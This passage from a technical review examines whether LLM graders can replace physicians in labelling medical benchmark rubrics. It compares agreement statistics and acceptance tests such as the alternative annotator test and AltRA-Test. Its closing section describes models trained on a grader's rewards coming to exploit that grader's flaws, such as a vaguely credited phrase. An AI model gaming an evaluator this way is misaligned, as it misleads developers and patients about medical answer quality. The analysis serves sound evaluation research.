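|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PanCanBench* | 2 oncology fellows | 424 | Kappa | 0.518 | 0.528 (GPT-5) | Each fellow, averaged |
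| Yan and colleagues, LiveMedBench | 2 physicians | 292 | Macro F1 | 0.89 | 0.76 (GPT-4.1) | Each physician, averaged |
| Zheng and colleagues, ClinConsensus | Cohorts of 90 and 45 physicians | 82,500 per cohort | Macro F1 | 0.772 | 0.759 (GPT-5.1), 0.826 (trained Qwen3-8B) | Each cohort, averaged |
| Zhang and colleagues, RubricsTree | 1 physician and 5 health experts | Not reported | Kappa | Not reported | 0.787 (Gemini 3 Flash) | Expert panel |
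| HealthBench | 186 physicians | 60,896 labels | Macro F1 | About 0.68 | 0.709 (GPT-4.1) | Individual physicians |
| JHealthBench-L | 8 physicians, in pairs | 997 | Macro F1 | 0.756 | 0.795 to 0.851 (nine graders) | Adjudicated labels |
| Med Evidence Bench | 3 physicians, with a fourth to break ties | 1,296 | Macro F1 | 0.904, each against the others | 0.930 (gpt-oss-120b) | Majority of three |

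The physicians' percent agreement is similar on HealthBench (77.5%), JHealthBench-L (75.6%) and ClinConsensus (about 77%), but their macro F1 is lower on HealthBench (about 0.68) than on JHealthBench-L (0.756) or ClinConsensus (0.772). This is because 77% of HealthBench's labels are "met", while the other two sets are close to balanced. The fellows' estimated agreement on *PanCanBench* is also similar, at 80%. If half the labels there were "met", their kappa would be about 0.60 at the same agreement, instead of 0.518.

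ClinConsensus gives the clearest evidence of differences between graders because it compares all three against the same labels. The trained Qwen3-8B's lead over GPT-5.1 must therefore come from the graders and their training, including any familiarity with the criteria. On LiveMedBench, GPT-4.1 falls 0.13 short of the physicians. This is also a real difference, because both comparisons use individual physicians as the reference.

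Adjudicated and majority labels are easier to match than one physician's labels, which raises the graders' figures on JHealthBench-L and both figures on Med Evidence Bench. If errors were independent and the labels balanced, two of Med Evidence Bench's physicians would agree with each other on about 85% of criteria. That is still higher than on most of the other rubric sets, so the choice of reference labels explains only part of the difference.

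Differences in the wording of criteria could help explain why macro F1 between physicians is 0.89 on LiveMedBench and 0.772 on ClinConsensus. LiveMedBench's criteria are often specific, such as whether the response identifies norovirus as the likely cause. ClinConsensus combines specific criteria with general ones about matters such as communication and safety, which leave more room for interpretation. However, LiveMedBench's two physicians also reviewed the quality of the same cases and criteria, which may have led them to interpret the criteria more similarly.

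**Seniority.** None of the studies isolates the effect of seniority. All three ClinConsensus graders agreed more with the cohort made up mostly of residents than with the senior cohort. For GPT-5.1, the senior physicians' slightly higher base rate can explain most of that difference, because it put them further from a strict grader. To isolate the effect of seniority, a study would need to measure agreement within each cohort and between the cohorts on the same responses.

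## Testing whether a grader can replace an expert

The comparisons so far put a grader's agreement figure next to the experts', and the reader has to judge whether the gap is small enough. A developer who wants to stop paying physicians for labels needs a yes-or-no rule that accounts for sampling error. Two recent procedures provide one. Both allow the grader to be somewhat worse than an expert, but they differ widely in how much.

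### Why "within the range of the experts" is not a test

A score between the lowest and highest expert's does not show that a grader performs at expert level, though some researchers conclude that it does. Adding experts can widen this range but never narrow it, and one careless expert can lower the bottom considerably. The conclusion also doesn't account for sampling error, which can put a grader inside the range on one set of responses and outside it on the next.

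*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal rule of this kind. It tested 54 models on 1,994 answers, most of them from systems that look up documents before answering. Three human annotators and each model compared every answer with a known correct answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Cohen's kappa between the annotators averaged 0.801, far above the values on most medical rubrics. But the annotators had the correct answer in front of them, had trained on worked examples, and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot, so their agreement is no guide to the ceiling for physicians who judge medical criteria.

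A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 models reached. It then received a z-score:

z = (model's average kappa with the annotators − average kappa between annotators) ÷ standard deviation of the kappas between annotators

Han and colleagues call a model "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. They classify 23 models as human-like and four as super-consistent.

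The standard deviation comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of annotators. If all three pairs had a kappa of 0.80, the standard deviation would be zero, and no model with a lower kappa could pass. If the pairs had kappas of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be 0.08, and a model with a kappa of 0.72 would count as human-like. The rule is easier to pass when agreement varies more between pairs, and scoring more answers doesn't change that.

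Widening the limit from 1 to 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, raises the number of accepted models from 27 to 33. A higher threshold makes a claim harder to establish in an ordinary significance test, but more models pass here because the absence of a clear difference counts as success.

### What a margin adds

A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the grader is worse than an expert by more than a margin the developer fixes in advance. The grader passes only if the data make that assumption implausible, so it fails when there is too little data. In a test for a difference, too little data leads to a result of "no significant difference", which readers easily mistake for equality.

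Suppose a physician matches the reference label on 82% of responses and a grader on 80%, and exactly one of the two matches it on a quarter of the responses. The developer will accept a shortfall of up to 5 percentage points:

| | 100 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Standard error | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| Lower limit (one-sided, 95%) | −0.10 | −0.046 |
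| Test for a difference | not significant | not significant |
| Non-inferiority test, margin 0.05 | fails | passes |

With 100 responses, the grader could be 10 points worse than the physician, so it fails. With 1,000, a shortfall of more than 5 points is implausible. The developer has to choose the margin, because statistics cannot determine how many extra errors are acceptable in return for cheaper and faster labels.

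### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a non-inferiority test for labels that have no known correct answer. It needs at least three annotators and works as follows:

1. Hold out one annotator. On each item, compute the share of the other annotators who gave the same label as the grader, and the share who gave the same label as the held-out annotator.
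2. Count how often the grader's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the grader's. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the grader's rate is higher than the annotator's rate minus the margin. If so, the grader has beaten that annotator.
4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the grader if it beats at least half of the annotators.

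The recommended margin is 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.20 for experts, because human labels cost more as expertise rises. A medical grader would therefore get the largest margin.

With three physicians and met or not-met labels, the grader and the physician it is compared with tie on most responses. Suppose the grader and physician A give the same label on 80 of 100 responses, all of which are ties. On eight of the other 20, physicians B and C disagree, so the grader and A each match one of them and tie again. On the remaining 12, B and C both agree with A eight times and with the grader four times. Ties count for both, so the grader's rate is (80 + 8 + 4) ÷ 100 = 0.92 and A's is (80 + 8 + 8) ÷ 100 = 0.96.

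The gap of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.035. With a margin of 0.20, the gap is 4.6 standard errors below the margin, so the grader beats physician A, even though it lost twice as many of the decisive responses as it won. With a margin of 0.10, the p-value is about 0.04. The grader would then not beat A, because the correction for three annotators requires a p-value of at most 0.027.

The 87% model from earlier gives a sense of how lenient the margin is. If three experts are each right with probability *r*, the grader is right with probability *s*, and errors are independent, then

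expected gap = (*r* − *s*) × (2*r* − 1)

If physicians are right on 87% of responses (*r* = 0.87), the gap reaches 0.20 only when the grader's accuracy, *s*, falls to 0.60. Given enough responses, a grader that is right on 61% of them would therefore pass as a replacement for the physicians.

Imbalanced labels make this worse. HealthBench's labels are consistent with physicians being right 87% of the time and about 86% of responses truly meeting the criterion. A grader that always answers "met" would then be right about as often as a physician, so its expected gap would be close to zero and it would usually pass the basic test with 100 responses. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for imbalanced labels, which developers should use for criterion-level grading.

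The basic test covered ten data sets and six models from 2024, such as GPT-4o. On nine of the data sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results varied between criteria within a data set. On images of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support for queer teenagers, which experts rated on ten aspects, all the models passed on sensitivity and none passed on four other aspects. Passing on an average of criteria is therefore weak evidence of passing on any one of them.

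### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test compares the grader with one person at a time, so each person has to label a reasonable number of items. In many data sets, different people label different items, or the published files omit who labelled what. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement by treating each item's labels as an anonymous set. Three of them, Calderon, Reichart and Dror, also created the earlier test. The new procedure works as follows:

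1. Draw as many items as the data set contains, at random and with replacement.
2. For each item drawn, pick *k* of its human labels, usually three. These form the human panel.
3. Copy the panel and replace one label, chosen at random, with the grader's. This gives the mixed panel.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected coefficient described earlier, for each panel over all the items drawn.
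5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin.
6. Repeat several hundred times. The grader passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

The margin grows with the experts' own disagreement:

margin = *c* × (3 ÷ *k*) × (1 − human alpha)

The default *c* of 0.1 lets the grader increase disagreement by up to 10%. The factor 3 ÷ *k* corrects for panel size, because replacing one of ten labels changes alpha less than replacing one of three.

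If the human alpha is 0.36, about the level of HealthBench's physicians, the margin for panels of three is 0.1 × 1 × 0.64 = 0.064, so the mixed panel's alpha has to be above 0.296. Only two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the grader, so if its base rate is similar to the experts', its own alpha with an expert can be one and a half times the margin, or 0.096, below the human alpha. The grader's alpha with an expert must then be at least 0.264, which is 73% of the experts' agreement with each other.

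This is much stricter than the earlier test. The table uses the 87% model, and its last row also assumes that half of the labels are "met":

| Test and margin | Grader accuracy needed in the long run |
|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test, 0.20 (experts) | 60% |
| Alternative annotator test, 0.10 (crowd workers) | 73% |
| AltRA-Test, *c* = 0.1 | 82% |

AltRA-Test also rejects the grader that always answers "met". On labels like HealthBench's, replacing one physician's label with a constant "met" would lower alpha from about 0.36 to about 0.12.

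### Simulations and results on real data

To check the procedure, Omar and colleagues simulated human annotators and graders who sometimes guessed when labeling items with known correct answers. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the graders that guessed less often than the annotators and fewer than 5% of those that guessed more often. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better graders. For the same share of wrongly accepted graders, the test accepted more good ones than the alternative annotator test or the Statistical Turing Test. The main simulations used four possible labels, and tasks with two labels, as in criterion-level grading, needed more items.

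The low rate of wrong acceptances partly reflects the sample size. If humans guess on 40% of items and the grader on 50%, the human alpha is about 0.36 and the mixed alpha about 0.32. This difference is within the margin, so the grader would pass with enough items, even though it is worse than the humans. A non-inferiority test is meant to allow this, so a grader that passes may still be somewhat worse than an expert.

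Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video, with up to 300 items from each. Because not every model can read every format, there were 201 pairs of model and data set. With the default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, 71 pairs passed (35.3%). When each model used its best prompt on each data set, 95 passed (47.3%). The 47.3% is somewhat inflated, because a model with up to five prompts has several chances to pass by luck on the same items. With the best single method, a majority vote over different prompts, 41.3% passed.

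In 49 of the 71 default passes, the grader's label raised the panel's alpha. The task affected whether a grader passed more than the model did. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other data sets, including one about loneliness where the human alpha was 0.90 and no panel that included a model exceeded 0.61. One image data set had independently established correct labels, which the average human matched 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. None of the 20 data sets contains physicians' labels on medical rubrics, so the pass rates do not predict how a medical grader would do.

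The test needs at least three human labels per item, and only about 1,700 of HealthBench's validation items have that many. That is enough for the calculation, but the result would apply to the rest of the data only if these items are typical of it. With two labels per item, a developer can still use the two-expert comparison described earlier, set a margin for the difference, and resample whole cases to find the lower limit of that difference.

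### Med Evidence Bench's acceptance rule

Zhao and colleagues set their own rule for the grader of Med Evidence Bench. They accept it if either of two conditions holds:

- its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or
- its 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' mean.

The first condition is a version of "within the range". The three physicians scored 0.883, 0.913 and 0.918. Depending on the formula, the lower quartile of three numbers is either the lowest or a value between the lowest and the middle one, so the threshold depends largely on the lowest-scoring physician. The grader passes because its score of 0.930 is above all three.

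The second condition is easier to meet with less data. The physicians' mean was 0.904, and the grader's interval from 159 cases extended about 0.015 on either side of its score. With the same number of cases, a grader that scored 0.87 would have an interval of about 0.855 to 0.885 and would fail both conditions. With a tenth of the cases, its interval would be about three times as wide, from 0.82 to 0.92, and it would pass. Oddly, the real grader does not meet this condition, because its whole interval lies above the physicians' mean.

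A non-inferiority rule would use the lower end of the interval instead. With a margin of 0.05, the grader's lower limit would have to exceed 0.904 − 0.05 = 0.854, and at 0.915 it does. The two rules disagree on critical-error detection, where "met" means that the response contains a dangerous mistake. The grader scored 0.906 with an interval of 0.825 to 0.970, and the physicians averaged 0.930. The published rule would accept the grader at this stage because the interval is wide enough to include 0.930, but the non-inferiority rule would reject it because 0.825 is below 0.930 − 0.05 = 0.880. A full test would also allow for the uncertainty in the physicians' mean by resampling the difference between the two scores.

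### Errors that graders share with experts and with each other

None of these tests can detect a mistake that the grader shares with the experts. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible grader in the alternative annotator test always predicts the annotators' majority vote. If most physicians hold an outdated belief about a drug, a grader that repeats it scores higher than one that corrects it.

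Defenders of these tests can reply that calling a grader a replacement means only that it is on par with the expert pool. Another physician from the same pool would probably hold the same belief, so the developer loses nothing by using the grader. Omar and colleagues also describe their verdict as relative to the people who supplied the labels. The reply is fair for a developer who would otherwise have hired one more physician.

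AltRA-Test is less convincing when one grader replaces a whole panel. The test replaces one label in three, but a developer who accepts the grader will usually drop the other two as well. In the 87% model, a majority of three physicians is right on 95.4% of responses because their independent mistakes rarely coincide. Running one grader three times improves accuracy little because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

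Using several different models may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch took the decision model Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven data sets with ordered rating scales, such as essay grades. Three language models from other companies gave Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 judgments (96.0%), compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. Larger models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors, and no panel of models was significantly more accurate than its best member.

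Some of these errors may reflect disputed labels. On the data sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. But the models also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they can replace people. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five models with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The figures are average correlations between two raters:

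| What the raters judged | Two models | Two humans | Model and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two, the models agree with each other about as much as humans do, but agreement between a model and a human is only 58% and 66% of that level. On task quality, which raters can check against stated requirements, it is 88%. If these correlations were values of alpha, AltRA-Test would reject the models on the first two at its default margin and accept them on task quality, given enough items. A replacement test can therefore catch a failure that measuring only agreement among models would miss.

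Mukherjee and colleagues also show that the choice of reference could reverse a verdict on whether a grader can replace an expert. When they compared the models' task-quality ratings with the average of all three humans' ratings instead of one human's at a time, the correlation rose from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two humans.

### Low agreement and rare criteria

AltRA-Test's margin grows with human disagreement, so a pass means little when the experts barely agree. If a grader labels at random with the right base rate, the mixed panel's alpha is about a third of the human alpha. For a human alpha of 0.05, the mixed alpha is about 0.017. The loss of 0.033 is well below the margin of 0.095, so the random grader passes. In the simulations, random graders began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when it is below 0.2.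 Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to publish the annotators' agreement because a developer could deliberately choose weak annotators to compare a grader with.

A grader can also pass overall while failing on the criteria that matter most. Suppose 1,000 pooled items include ten responses that give dangerous reassurance. The grader misses the reassurance in all ten, though every physician notices it, and is as good as a physician on the other items. If half of all labels are "met", the ten misses lower the mixed panel's alpha by about 0.013. With a human alpha of 0.55, the margin is 0.045, so the grader passes easily.

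Safety criteria need a separate test with many responses that contain dangerous statements. If a physician and a grader each detect 85% of these statements, independently of each other, a developer needs about 160 statements for an 80% chance of showing that the grader's detection rate is no more than 10 percentage points below the physician's. If 5% of responses contain one, the developer would have to collect about 3,200 responses, or deliberately select or write responses that do.

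The same weakness applies to groups of experts. On a data set about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed AltRA-Test against the whole pool of raters, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. A medical grader could likewise be tested separately against physicians from different specialties or countries.

### Responses that change after the test

Passing the test shows only that the grader can replace an expert on responses like those in the sample. Training a model on the grader's rewards changes the model's responses, and much of the recorded gain can then come from the grader's mistakes, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

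A flaw that is small at the time of the test can therefore become large during training. If a grader wrongly credits a vague phrase that appears in 2% of responses, and labels 87% of the others correctly, its overall accuracy is about 85%. If training raises the share of responses with that phrase to 60%, accuracy falls to about 35%, although the grader has not changed. A developer can guard against this by repeating the test during training with new physician labels on the current model's responses, including many that the grader scores highest.
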